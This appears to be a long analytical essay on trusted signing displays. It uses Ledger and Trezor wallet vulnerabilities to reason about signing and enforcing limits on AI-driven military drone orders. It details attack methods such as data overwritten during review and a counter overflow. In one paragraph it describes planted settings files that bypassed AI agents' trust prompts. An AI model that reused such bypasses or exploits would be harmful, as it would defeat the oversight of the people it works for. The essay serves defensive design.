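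The fallback also makes it hard to withdraw a bad descriptor. In a forum thread on the standard, *EIP-7730*, one participant argued that a wallet could refuse to clear-sign once the attestation was revoked. Another wanted a separate "removed - malicious" state. The second seems safer, because without it a contract known to be malicious could look like a new one that nobody has described, and the owner might sign blind.

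A wallet could instead block everything it can't describe. *ERC-8283*, a proposal for a decentralised registry, warns that the present registry could then become a "bottlenecked whitelist" of approved contracts. Ethereum's developers dislike this because anyone is supposed to be able to publish a program. A ministry would probably want such a list for its orders, with the device refusing everything else, but whoever maintained the list would decide what officials could order.

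### Adoption in 2026

According to Bankless' *Ethereum's Clear Signal*, more than 40 protocols had published descriptors by May 2026, including Aave, a large lending service, and Safe, whose wallet Bybit had used. Trezor (2026) later added clear signing to four of its models and called it its flagship security feature of the year. Sourcify lists an implementation by the wallet maker Ambire and two software libraries that other wallets can use.

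Coverage is still thin compared with the millions of contracts Sourcify hopes to reach. Sourcify worries that the working group may have built something wallet makers don't need, and asks them whether their devices can hold a full descriptor and check its attestations. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* says a transaction from another company's wallet appears in clear form on a Ledger only if that company has an agreement with Ledger.

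### Trust in the descriptor's author

With clear signing, the descriptor's author chooses the words on the device, and a tampered host no longer can. The format lets authors hide a field entirely or show only one entry from a list. In one of Castillo and colleagues' examples, the device shows only the first recipient of a payment to many people. Small screens make such shortcuts tempting, but two transactions that differ only in the hidden part then look the same.

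The author can hide a field more safely by listing the values it may have. The wallet then hides the field but should raise an error if the actual value isn't on the list. If the list has only one value, the signer loses no information by not seeing the field. A military descriptor could hide a format version number this way.

Honest authors can also leave out something important. The Ethereum tutorial turns an exchange of tokens into the sentence "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". The sentence omits the recipient of the WETH, a token form of ether, which the same descriptor lists in a separate field. The standard allows a wallet to show the sentence instead of the fields. If malware replaced the recipient with the attacker's address, the sentence would stay the same. Castillo and colleagues recommend making the fields available too, but do not require it.

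The device also depends on outside sources for names. The creator of a worthless token can name it "USDT", and a token whose name contains "to vitalik.eth" could make a payment appear to go to that address. Drone orders would have the same weakness if the device took the name "river bridge" from a list that someone could edit.

Moving trust to the descriptor is still an improvement, because a descriptor is a public file that auditors can examine for weeks before anyone relies on it. In the Bybit theft, the attackers showed a false page to a few chosen people and restored the original page minutes after the false order went through. But an error in a descriptor misleads every approver who uses it. If a descriptor labelled the armed setting "unarmed", a whole board of officials would see the wrong label, even if every screen worked perfectly.

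The three flaws that Ledger published in August were in the device's own software, in the link between the data it displayed and the data it signed. None involved a dishonest descriptor or a broken screen, so the bulletins don't contradict Ledger (2026), which in May had advertised readable transactions "on a screen an attacker cannot tamper with".

### Data that changed during review

When a host requests a signature from a Ledger, an app on the device stores the data in memory, displays them and waits for the owner to press a button. In Security Bulletin 023, Ledger (2026) explains that the host could send another command during this wait and overwrite part of the stored data while the screen still showed the old version. Once the owner approved, the app signed whatever was then in memory.

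Long commands made the attack practical because they arrive in pieces. An app might store the opening fields when it received the first piece, but update the displayed fields only after it had the rest. The attacker could send the first piece and stop. The unfinished command caused no error and left the review on the screen unchanged, so the owner could not notice the attack.

The attacker had to control the connection to the device, for example through malware on the computer. Only apps that failed to reject such commands at some point were exposed, and what the attacker could change depended on the command. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* (2026) gives the example of an owner who approves a small transfer while the device signs an unlimited permission for the attacker to take tokens. Ledger found the flaw in its own review and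 has no evidence that anyone used it against customers.

The rival wallet maker OneKey reproduced the attack on an older version of Ledger's Ethereum app, and OneKey's founder announced, "We hacked ledger." *OneKey 'hacked' already-patched Ledger app* (Lyon, 2026) quotes Guillemet's reply that attacking an old version after the fix was "a lab exercise, not a finding". It was a lab exercise, but it independently confirmed that the attack worked.

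The flaw violated the requirement that an order not change between reading and signing. Copying the order into the device's own memory doesn't prevent such a change if the host can still write to that memory. Ledger's fix makes the device refuse new commands until it has answered the pending one. After the button press, apps also check again that nothing has replaced the data under review.

The military examples here and below are hypothetical, as nobody has publicly reported these faults in a military device. Suppose an official is reading "Observe the river bridge, no weapons" when a hacked host sends the start of another order, which changes the weapons setting. Her screen still shows "no weapons" when she presses "approve", but the device signs an armed mission. Reading more carefully would only give the attacker more time.

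In March 2026, a researcher reported a related flaw in Trezor. Trezor's *EIP-712 Domain Spoofing via Double-Fetch* (2026) describes how a tampered host could make the screen show a trusted app's name while the device signed for a different app. In a double fetch, software reads the same data twice, and an attacker can change the data between reads. The equivalent on a military device would be a screen that showed "training fleet" while the signature was valid for the combat fleet.

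### A list of 257 operations counted as one

Some transactions contain a list of operations, and a descriptor can tell the device to show them one after another. In Security Bulletin 024, Ledger (2026) reports that its Ethereum app stored the number of entries in a field of eight bits, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Larger numbers started again from zero:

$$257 \bmod 256 = 1.$$

The device therefore showed only the last of 257 operations, but its signature authorised all of them. By the same arithmetic, it would have counted a list of 300 operations as having 44.

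Felipe Manzano of the security company Bitfinding reported the flaw in March 2026. In a test on a private copy of the Ethereum network, the device showed one operation and signed. The contract accepted the signature, and the network carried out all 257 operations. The test involved a single signer and no real money.

A real attacker would have needed a tampered host, a contract that accepted more than 255 entries, and a descriptor that looped over them. Ledger considers this combination rare because many contracts limit the length of such lists. But the attack did not require blind signing or an unusual setting, so even an owner who read every screen carefully was exposed.

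The screen left out most of what the signature covered, violating the requirement to show everything. The device and the contract also interpreted the same data differently, with the device counting one operation and the contract 257.

Ledger warns that in a wallet with several signers, every affected device would show the same error. The attacker would still need the required number of signatures, but everyone who signed would have seen the same harmless entry. The contract could check their signatures but not what their screens had shown.

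For example, a military order might list 257 targets, the last of which is an abandoned radar station. If three officials each see only the radar station and approve, the drones hold a valid order to strike 256 places that none of the officials saw. Limiting orders to, say, 20 targets would prevent this if both the officials' devices and the drones rejected anything longer. The devices could instead show all 257 targets correctly, but the officials would still need time to read them.

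Giving the officials different brands of device would help, but different manufacturers can make similar mistakes. NVD's *CVE-2026-65058* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in three Trezor models. The owner had to confirm only the first part of the data for a contract call, but the device signed all of it, so an attacker could change the rest.

### A permission signed as a payment

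On Ethereum, an owner can send tokens to an address or give that address permission to take tokens later. Both operations contain an address and a quantity in the same order, and differ only in the short function code in front. In Security Bulletin 025, Ledger (2026) reports that its Ethereum app could confuse the two operations when an owner swapped one currency for another.

The owner reviewed the swap in a separate Exchange app on the device and accepted the currency, the quantity and the address to pay. The Ethereum app then signed the payment without asking again. It checked that the address and quantity matched what the owner had accepted, but not that the operation was a payment. A tampered host or dishonest swap provider could submit a permission instead of a payment, with the same address and quantity, and the device would sign it without showing it to the owner.

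Several things limited the harm. Only the swap provider could use the permission, and only for the amount the owner had already agreed to pay. Taking the tokens required a second transaction, and until then the owner could revoke the permission. The swap would also fail, which would alert the owner. Ledger knows of no victims, but it acknowledges that the flaw broke its rule against signing anything the owner has not accepted.

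The signer must see what kind of action she is approving. Suppose an official approves one strike on a set of coordinates, to be carried out now with at most two missiles, but the device signs a standing authority to fire up to two missiles at those coordinates whenever the force chooses. The coordinates and the missile limit match, so checking only those two fields would not reveal the difference.

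The limits that protected Ledger's customers would be less effective here. A family might move into the building next week, while the standing authority is still valid. The official could revoke the authority only if the drones could receive her message. She might also notice that no strike had followed, blame a technical fault and approve another order, leaving the force with both the standing authority and the new order.

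Ledger's fix checks that the operation is a payment before comparing the address and quantity. It also rejects extra data at the end of the transaction, which the old version accepted. A ministry could use a stricter rule for any device that passes an approved order from one program to another. The first program would record the digest of the complete order that the official saw, and the second would sign only an order with the same digest.

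### Certifying a device once

Ledger fixed all three flaws with software updates, so nobody had to replace a device. But this also means a hardware certificate can't guarantee that the screen shows what the device signs, because that depends on its software version.

In August 2025, a change to the code that Ledger's apps share introduced the fault in Bulletin 023. A laboratory that examined an app in July 2025 would have correctly found no such fault. It never affected the device's operating system or firmware, so a certificate for those parts would have stayed accurate. The fault appeared and disappeared within about a year, so it could have fallen between the vulnerability assessments that the eIDAS rules require every two years.

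Customers also had to wait for corrections that Ledger had already written:

| Bulletin | Correction written or merged | First release with that correction | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 023 (shared code) | 8 June 2026 | 21 August 2026 | 74 |
| 024 | 5 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 112 |
| 025 | 25 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 92 |

Ledger had already added protection against the problem in Bulletin 023 to its Ethereum app on 13 August. That release left out the fix for Bulletin 024, even though Ledger had merged it in May. The company published a corrected version only after the person who had reported the flaw pointed out the omission.

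Trezor had a similar lapse. Trezor's *Ethereum's SLIP-24 payment-request branch in production firmware signs attacker calldata* (2026) describes how a safeguard against extra data in swaps was inactive in the firmware customers used. A reviewer who read only the source code could have missed both problems, so a certifier should test the software that officials will install.

A ministry would also need to know which firmware and app versions each official's device was running. Ledger cautions that updating the firmware alone does not replace a faulty app. If every new version needed a six-month laboratory examination, officials would have to use a device with a known flaw or go without one while they waited.

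Automated tests could shorten this wait. They could send commands during a review, submit lists of 255, 256 and 257 entries, and try every kind of action with the same address and quantity, comparing the screen with the signed data each time. Display faults recur often enough to justify testing every release this way. Ledger's earlier bulletins include a 2021 flaw in which the Ethereum app did not display some transaction data, and a 2023 flaw in which its computer software misread some EIP-712 messages. Once an urgent correction had passed these tests, a ministry could release it and have the laboratory complete its examination afterwards.

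## Writing a military order so that a screen can show it

A wallet can describe a contract call in words because the call has a fixed layout and a descriptor explains each part. A signing device could do the same for a military order if the order also had fixed fields with fixed meanings. Armed forces have written some of their orders this way for decades, mainly so that computers in different headquarters could exchange them.

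### Air tasking orders

An air tasking order lists the missions that aircrews will fly on a given day. The United States and its NATO allies write it in message text formats, in which each line starts with a name that determines what the rest contains. A simplified, invented line might be:

`TARGET/RIVER BRIDGE/GRID 4471 8820/181500Z/181800Z//`

Slashes separate the fields, and a field's position in the line gives its meaning. The last two fields give the start and end times on the 18th of the month. "Z" stands for Greenwich time, so "18:00" refers to the same hour for the official and the drones.

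A device could translate this line into words using a short table. The formats also allow free-text remarks. A format for signed drone orders has to leave these out, because a drone's AI might guess what an unclear remark means, whereas a pilot can ask.

Length is a problem too. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than 2,000 sorties on a typical day. At five seconds per sortie, an official would need nearly three hours to read an order listing one day's sorties.

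### Battle Management Language and C2SIM

Battle Management Language (BML) extends the idea to ground forces. US Army researchers began work on it around 2000 because they wanted commanders to direct simulated units in exercises without staff retyping every order. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a version for coalitions in 2014 and replaced it in 2020 with C2SIM, short for "Command and Control Systems – Simulation Systems Interoperation". Under C2SIM, as TNO's *C2SIM in nutshell* explains, each country keeps its own command system and exchanges information with the others in a common form. (TNO is a Dutch research organisation.)

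BML orders answer five questions: who, what, where, when and why. Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb turned these into a formal grammar in 2006. Its basic rule for an order is roughly

$$\text{Order} \to \text{Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected) Where Start (End) Why Label (Modifiers)}$$

The tasker gives the order, the taskee carries it out, and the label lets later orders refer back to this one. An order can omit the parts in brackets if the verb doesn't need them. The bridge mission would look like this:

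| Question | Entry | What the format has to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The official orders drone team 3 | Which twelve aircraft make up team 3 |
| What | Observe | Whether observing includes jamming radios |
| Where | River bridge | The coordinates, and how far from them the drones may fly |
| When | 15:00 to 18:00, Greenwich time | Whether the drones must leave or land by 18:00 |
| Why | Protect a convoy | Whether the drones may act on the reason |

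None of the five questions is about weapons, so "no weapons" would have to be a modifier, which is optional. If someone left it out, the drones would use whatever default their designers had chosen. A format for armed drones should have a compulsory weapons field, and the drones should reject any order that lacks this field.

The "why" field is useful to human subordinates because under mission command, NATO's command philosophy, the commander states the purpose and leaves much of the method to them. *Meaningful Human Command* questions whether all of mission command's principles can apply to machines. A simple simulator can ignore the reason, but a language model on a drone might treat "protect a convoy" as grounds for attacking a car that comes too close. The drones' software should either ignore this field or accept only a short list of codes with defined effects.

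Researchers have tried these languages on robots. In about 2012 a group from the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE and two universities used BML to direct a team of ground robots and a small aircraft. Their software translated each order into commands for the robots' control systems. NATO's modelling and simulation centre in Rome has done similar work with simulated robots. These trials suggest a few fixed fields can hold enough detail for a machine to act on. Their purpose was to get different systems working together, so we can learn little from them about what happens when an attacker alters an order.

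A ministry could build a signed format on C2SIM, but it would have to add its own rules for signatures and displays. TNO notes that C2SIM covers what systems exchange but not how they exchange it. C2SIM messages identify units by 36-character codes that mean nothing to a reader, so the device would need a protected list to turn a code into "drone team 3". Users can also extend C2SIM with new kinds of task, and a device should refuse any extension it can't display.

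### Orders in ordinary speech

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is a prize challenge for software that turns a commander's intent into machine commands without forms. When DIU announced it, Lieutenant General Donovan said he wanted people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". The competition has five phases, and The Decoder reports that the later ones include acquiring and engaging targets. The results are not yet public.

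Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two of the companies chosen to compete in the trial. Its sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. A translation error could still change the target, for example if the software turned "the railway bridge" into the coordinates of the river bridge.

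Interest in spoken orders goes beyond drones. *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in October to explore the technology for combat vehicles.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives examples of commands that the software must handle. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is fairly easy to put into fields. Another command has the vehicles hold position, save their batteries and await further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The command doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line, such as report it, retreat or open fire.

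A form with a compulsory field for "action if the condition is met" would make the commander fill this gap. A language model may fill it with a plausible guess, and the commander may not notice that the command was incomplete.

Under the guidance for companies, the software should also keep working when jamming cuts it off from the operator, and Breaking Defense writes that the software must adapt its plan to new information. A signature given at launch can't cover a plan the software makes an hour later, so such orders need to set limits rather than give exact instructions. The guidance requires the software to show realistically whether the operator can still contact the vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

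### Signing the words, the translation or both

Suppose the official says, "Keep an eye on the river bridge until six, and don't shoot." A model translates this into an order to observe the bridge, with weapons off, until 18:00 Greenwich time. She could sign her sentence, the translation or both.

If she signs only the sentence, she knows exactly what she has approved, but her signature doesn't cover the translation, which happens afterwards. One version of the model might translate "don't shoot" into an order that also keeps the radio jammers off, while the next version leaves them on. Two drones with different versions could then fly different missions under the same valid signature.

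Signing only the translation protects the data that the drones act on, which is why Chepuri and Srivastava chose it for their hospital robots, but it doesn't ensure that the data match what the official meant. If the model translated "until six" as six in the morning when she meant the evening, she has to notice the error on the device. Without a reliable copy of her words, investigators also can't tell later whether she misspoke or the model mistranslated her order.

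She can sign both by having the device combine the digests of her words $w$ and the structured order $s$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(H(w) \,\|\, H(s))\big).$$

Investigators can then compare the two. The signature doesn't prove that they agree, however, and if they differ, the drones should always follow $s$. The formula makes this easy to enforce, because the drones can check the signature with just $s$ and the digest $H(w)$. They never have to receive the sentence, so their AI can't reinterpret it.

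Signing both seems best by these criteria. For spoken orders, $w$ should include the recording, because a transcript may already contain "fifty" where the official said "fifteen". The device must show the transcript and the fields together, and it must word the fields using fixed templates, not the model that translated the order.

### Explanations written by AI

Planning software could still add an explanation, such as "Routine patrol, same route as yesterday." The explanation might help an official spot an error, but it might also be false, and a tired official could read it and skip the fields.

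The device should therefore show the explanation separately from the order, for instance on a later page with a different background and the heading "Written by AI, not part of the order". The device's protected software has to draw this heading itself. It should also limit the explanation to plain text of a fixed length, so that it can't push a field off the screen or imitate one. Otherwise the explanation could contain a line reading "Weapons: off" when the real field reads "on".

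The ministry should store the explanation for investigators, since it may have influenced the decision, but the drones should not receive it.

### Nuclear orders

"Line Bravo" raises another problem, because the command only names the line, and its location is on a map stored elsewhere. Nuclear forces have used orders that refer to other documents since before any drone unit existed.

An aide who stays near the US president carries a briefcase known as the football. It contains emergency procedures, war plans and arrangements for communicating with the Pentagon and allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*. In a crisis, the president can choose from a book of prepared options, which range from a strike on a few military targets to an all-out attack on Russia's nuclear forces, leadership and industry (Gronlund, 2018). If there is time, the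 president can also ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

The president then identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with a code from a card called the biscuit. The code shows that the speaker has the president's card, but not that he understood the option he chose. Judging from public descriptions, the code is also the same whichever option he chooses, whereas a digital signature becomes invalid if anyone changes the order.

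People provide some of the missing protection. The defence secretary or a Pentagon officer may confirm that the order came from the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure that the president was "fully informed". The conference partly serves as a trusted display, because people explain the option to the president before the order goes out.

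The order to the launch crews can be short because the crews already have the plans. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said it was about 150 characters long, including the choice of plan and the launch time. That would fit on two 80-character screens, even though the plan it names could destroy a country.

### Naming a plan safely

A drone order could work the same way: "Carry out Plan 7 at 15:00." The official's device and the drones each store a copy of Plan 7, but her signature covers only the number and the time. If someone edits the drones' copy to add a strike, the signature stays valid and her screen looks the same, but the drones carry out the edited plan. The order therefore fails the test that orders with different effects must look different.

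To prevent this, the order has to carry the digest of the plan she saw:

$$o = (\text{Plan } 7,\ \text{version } 3,\ H(P_S),\ \text{15:00}).$$

The drones compute the digest of their own copy and act only if $H(P_F) = H(P_S)$.

The plan may itself name a map, a target list and rules for using weapons. If the digest covers only their names, an attacker can edit the target list instead of the plan. The digest should therefore include the digests of all the attachments $A_1, \dots, A_k$:

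$$H\big(P \,\|\, H(A_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(A_k)\big).$$

A change to any attachment then changes the result. If the attachments name further documents, those need the same treatment.

The order also needs a version number, because a digest can show that two copies are identical but not that they are current. If planners withdrew version 2 of a plan after a hospital opened near the target, an order with that version's digest would still match the copy on any drone that had missed the update. With version numbers, the ministry can set a minimum version in advance, and the device and the drones can reject anything older. The order still needs the digest, because someone could save an altered plan under the same version number.

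The digest is for the drones, and the official can't tell from it whether the plan is a patrol or a bombing. Her device therefore has to store the plan, check its digest and display its contents. A long plan would take hours to read, but the main advantage of an order by reference is that she can read it carefully weeks before anyone needs it, rather than during a crisis. The device can record which version she approved, and on the day it can show "Plan 7, version 3, unchanged since you approved it on 4 May", followed by the time and other new details. The drawback is that the area around the target may have changed since she approved the plan.

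### A track number on the USS Vincennes

Some references point to things that change every second. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter.

Warships share their radar contacts under track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while another American ship, the USS Sides, gave it 4131. Their linked computers matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept 4131. According to later analyses, 4474 was then reassigned to a distant military aircraft that was descending. The airliner was climbing, but when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, he was told that it was descending, which fitted an attack.

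The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, confirmed from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing. It attributed the false reports of a descent largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The reused number is therefore a plausible but unproven contributing cause.

An order to "intercept track 4474" would have the same weakness, and a digest can't fix it, because the data behind a live track are supposed to change. The order could instead carry a snapshot of the track with its position $x_0$ at time $t_0$. The drones would refuse if the object now under that number couldn't have travelled from there to its present position $x$:

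$$|x - x_0| > v_{\max}\,(t - t_0).$$

An aircraft flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers about 17 kilometres in a minute. If track 4474 appeared 100 kilometres away one minute after the official signed, the number must now refer to something else. The ministry could also ban reusing a number while an order naming it is still valid.

This check would not have protected the airliner from a crew that selected the aircraft it intended to but mistook it for a fighter, because a snapshot labelled "hostile fighter" would still have matched the airliner's position.

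### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children, according to a letter in which Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary why the school had been on the target list. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

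A trusted display would probably have shown this target as the database recorded it, as a military facility at those coordinates. The school was reportedly on a target list, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and an order can refer to an entry on such a list much as it refers to a plan. The digest would have matched the stored entry, and the signature would have been valid. These checks only compare data with other data, so they would not have revealed that the building was a school.

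The Pentagon had still not released its full account in September, so most of the details come from officials speaking to journalists. These officials disagree about the role of AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the base was probably on a list compiled over decades. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a later Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts. The outdated information about the building appears in nearly every account.

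A display could have shown how old that information was, but a "last validated" date might have been recent and reassuring. According to Kaine's letter, the military kept revalidating the target even though an analyst had raised concerns in 2019. It would have been more useful to show the date of the newest image that somebody had compared with the entry.

The analyst's warning should have been on the screen too. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, nobody involved in the strike saw it, because the relevant systems weren't connected. A device can show "one unresolved objection" only if the objection has been added to the target's entry.

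Better warnings might not have been enough. The Pentagon's targeting software already had alerts about outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

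A ministry could have both the device and the drones refuse any target whose newest evidence is older than a set limit, such as 30 days. Commanders will want a way round the limit in an emergency. The ministry could allow a waiver that requires extra signatures and adds a line to the order, such as "newest image nine years old, age limit waived", so that every approver sees the waiver before signing.

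## Showing limits when the force chooses its own means

An age limit on target evidence helps only when an order names its target. Suppose a commander instead asks the official to send 40 drones, each with two munitions, to attack armed vehicles in a valley for 90 minutes. The vehicles are moving, nobody knows how many there are, and the drones will choose among them after she signs. Her device can show the limits on that choice but not which vehicles the drones will hit, and the limits are of little use unless something on the drones enforces them.

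### The set of permitted actions

The original test for a display was that orders with different effects must look different. It used an effect, $E(o)$, that somebody could in principle work out from the order and the circumstances. For these drones the effect also depends on the AI model $M$ that picks the targets and on the situation $s$ that the drones meet, so it is more accurate to write $E(o, M, s)$. The official can find out which version of the model the drones run, but nobody knows $s$ when she signs. If the valley turns out to hold 30 armed vehicles and the drones may hit up to 12 of them, the number of possible sets of targets is

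$$\sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{30}{k} = 194{,}129{,}627,$$

and her one signature covers them all.

The order does settle what the drones may do. Let $A(o)$ be the set of courses of action that the order allows, each running from launch to landing. The test then becomes

$$A(o_1) \neq A(o_2) \implies D(o_1) \neq D(o_2).$$

Orders that allow different things must look different on the screen, even if they might lead to the same result. Two orders might be identical except that one caps the drones at 12 munitions and the other has no cap. If the drones find three vehicles and use one munition on each, both orders have the same effect, so the original test would let the device show the same text for both. The new test would require different text, because the order without a cap allows 80 strikes.

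$A(o)$ has to consist of whole missions because some limits can't be applied to a single action. If an order allows twelve strikes, the thirteenth may hit the same kind of vehicle in the same field as the twelfth and be outside the order only because of the count.

### A screen for forty drones

With a cap of 12 munitions, the device could show a map and the following text, which fits on three screens of 80 characters:

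```
ARMED STRIKE, not an exercise
Area 6 x 4 km (24 sq km), see map
15:00 to 16:30 Greenwich time
Up to 12 strikes; 40 drones carry 80 munitions
Targets: vehicles the software identifies as armed
Drones choose which vehicles
```

From this the official learns that the order allows at most 12 strikes within 24 square kilometres. Without the cap, it would allow 80. The screen should show both numbers, because there could be up to 80 strikes if the cap fails. A strike here means releasing one munition, so the cap doesn't limit how many people die. A single munition could hit a vehicle parked beside a crowded bus.

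The line about targets describes what the software does, because nobody can guarantee a claim about the vehicles themselves, such as the shorter "Armed vehicles only." The device also can't name the vehicles. Planning software could list the ones it predicts the drones will choose, but the list might be out of date before launch, so it belongs with the AI-written explanations that the signature doesn't cover.

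Even "24 square kilometres" can be false if the designers apply the boundary to the wrong thing. Suppose each drone must stay inside the rectangle but its munitions can fly a further kilometre. The area in which they could land is then

$$24 + 2(6 + 4) \times 1 + \pi \times 1^2 \approx 47 \text{ km}^2,$$

or almost twice what the official approved. The limit has to apply to the point of impact, with a margin for munitions that miss. With a margin of 50 metres on every side, the drones could aim at only about 23 square kilometres.

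### A component that blocks everything else

A trusted display can guarantee that the signed order contains a cap of 12, but whether the drones stop at 12 depends on how their makers built them. If the cap reaches the AI only as a sentence in its instructions, the machines can still release all 80 munitions. The text on the screen would match the order and be wrong about the mission. Let $B(o)$ be the set of courses of action that the machines can actually carry out once they have the order. The displayed limits are true only if

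$$B(o) \subseteq A(o).$$

An enforcing component is a mechanism, separate from the AI, that blocks actions outside the signed limits. On a drone, it would sit between the AI and the weapon release, and every command to a munition would have to pass through it. It would check the signature itself and read the limits from the order, because an AI's summary could be wrong.

Attacks on civilian AI agents have already shown why the component must be separate. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, reviewed five documented incidents in which attackers stole or misused the credentials of software developers or their AI agents. In one, settings files planted in code repositories bypassed the prompts meant to make agents ask for trust. The safeguards ran inside the agent, so material the agent read could switch them off. A drone whose AI enforces its own limits would have the same weakness if an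 enemy could influence what the AI saw.

Ganesan's remedy is a small program called an authenticator, which runs separately from the agent and holds the agent's keys. When the agent contacts a website, the software that manages the connection, not the AI model, supplies the address, and the authenticator ties the signature to that address. A drone needs the same arrangement for its measurements. The component that enforces the limits should take the position from the navigation hardware and the munition count from the release mechanism, so that the check doesn't depend on the AI being right about where it is or how many times it has struck.

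The component can enforce a limit only by blocking actions that would break it. It can enforce "no more than 12 munitions" by blocking the thirteenth release, but it can't enforce "protect the convoy", because drones that do nothing would break that instruction and leave no action to block. The official may sign such a purpose, but the device shouldn't list it among the limits.

Whether the screen is accurate also depends on which drones receive the order. An older model might accept a cap on strikes but be unable to enforce it. The device therefore needs a protected record of the limits that each type of drone can enforce. If the official selects a type that can't count its munitions, the device should refuse the order or show "up to 80 strikes" instead of "up to 12 strikes".

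### How firmly a machine can keep each limit

The table runs from the limits that a machine can enforce most firmly to those for which nobody has a mechanical test.

| Limit | What the enforcing component compares | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The drone's clock and the signed start and end | Someone sets the clock wrongly before launch |
| Number of munitions | Releases so far and the signed cap | Drones without radio contact count separately |
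| Area | The expected point of impact and the boundary | An enemy jams or fakes satellite signals |
| Recall | The age of the last permission to continue and a signed maximum | Jamming stops the strikes early |
| Protected sites | The expected point of impact and a list of coordinates | The list omits a site |
| Target class | A classifier's result and the signed class | The classifier mistakes a tractor for an armoured car |
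| Proportionality | No known test | A simple number replaces a judgment |
| Intent | No known test | The AI guesses what the commander would want |

Time is the easiest limit for a drone to follow because the drone carries its own clock, and an ordinary quartz clock drifts by about a tenth of a second in 90 minutes. The designers still have to decide whether a 16:30 deadline applies to a munition's release or its impact.

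A cap on munitions is harder to enforce than it looks, because it covers 40 machines that may lose touch with one another. Suppose each drone counts its own releases and those the others report, and stops when the total reaches 12. If jamming isolates all of them, each counts only its own two munitions, so none reaches 12 and together they can release 80. The ministry could prevent this by loading only 12 munitions across the force, or by issuing 12 single-use release permits before launch and letting no drone fire without one. Either way the cap holds without radio contact, though the drone closest to a target may be unable to fire.

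A recall order can't reach a jammed drone. To address this, the designers can let strikes continue only if the drones receive a fresh signed message every five minutes. If the official recalls the drones, or jamming cuts them off, the last permission runs out within five minutes. The device could then truthfully show "Recall stops new strikes within 5 minutes", whereas "Recall possible" would be true only if the enemy didn't jam the radio link.

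Limits on the kind of target are much weaker, because they depend on how accurately software recognises targets. Suppose the valley contains 10 armed vehicles and 500 civilian ones, and a classifier recognises 95% of the armed vehicles but wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. (These figures are invented.) It would flag about 9.5 armed vehicles and five civilian ones. If the drones struck 12 of the flagged vehicles at random, about four would be civilian. Displaying the 1% error rate might reassure an official who didn't think about how many civilian vehicles there were. The expected number of wrongly flagged vehicles would be more useful to her, but estimating it would require a recent traffic count.

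When an order bans strikes near protected sites, the component can reliably refuse an impact within 200 metres of a listed hospital, but the list may be wrong. The ban would not have protected the school in Minab, which the database recorded as a military building. The device should therefore show the number of listed sites and the date of the list instead of "no strikes near schools or hospitals".

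The proportionality rule in the law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, writes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders must determine for themselves what is proportionate, as an individual assessment rather than "compliance with an objective measure". She adds that international case law has developed a standard, the "reasonable military commander", that is at least meant to be objective. A court can apply that standard to the evidence after an attack, but it includes no quantity that a drone could measure beforehand. A component could block a strike if a camera detected more than three people near the target vehicle. This might save lives, but the screen should describe it as a limit on detected people, because three deaths could still be excessive if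 the vehicle had little military value.

### Signed mandates for AI agents

People who let AI agents shop for them also choose between approving one exact action and approving a range of actions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, has a procedure for each. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees and approves the final basket, which the merchant has already signed. The user's approval contains the basket's hash, so nobody can swap the goods afterwards. A user who will be absent approves constraints instead. The agent later fills a basket, signs for it with its own key and presents the user's signed constraints as proof of its authority. AP2's overview calls the approval of exact items a "cart mandate" and the approval of conditions an "intent mandate".

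The second name is slightly misleading, because the software checks constraints rather than the user's intent. Anyone who defines a new type of constraint must supply an algorithm for evaluating it. "Shoes under €100" can qualify, but "shoes I'll like" can't unless someone reduces it to a list of brands or colours. A military format should adopt this rule, so that the device shows a line as a limit only if there is a published method for deciding whether an action would break it.

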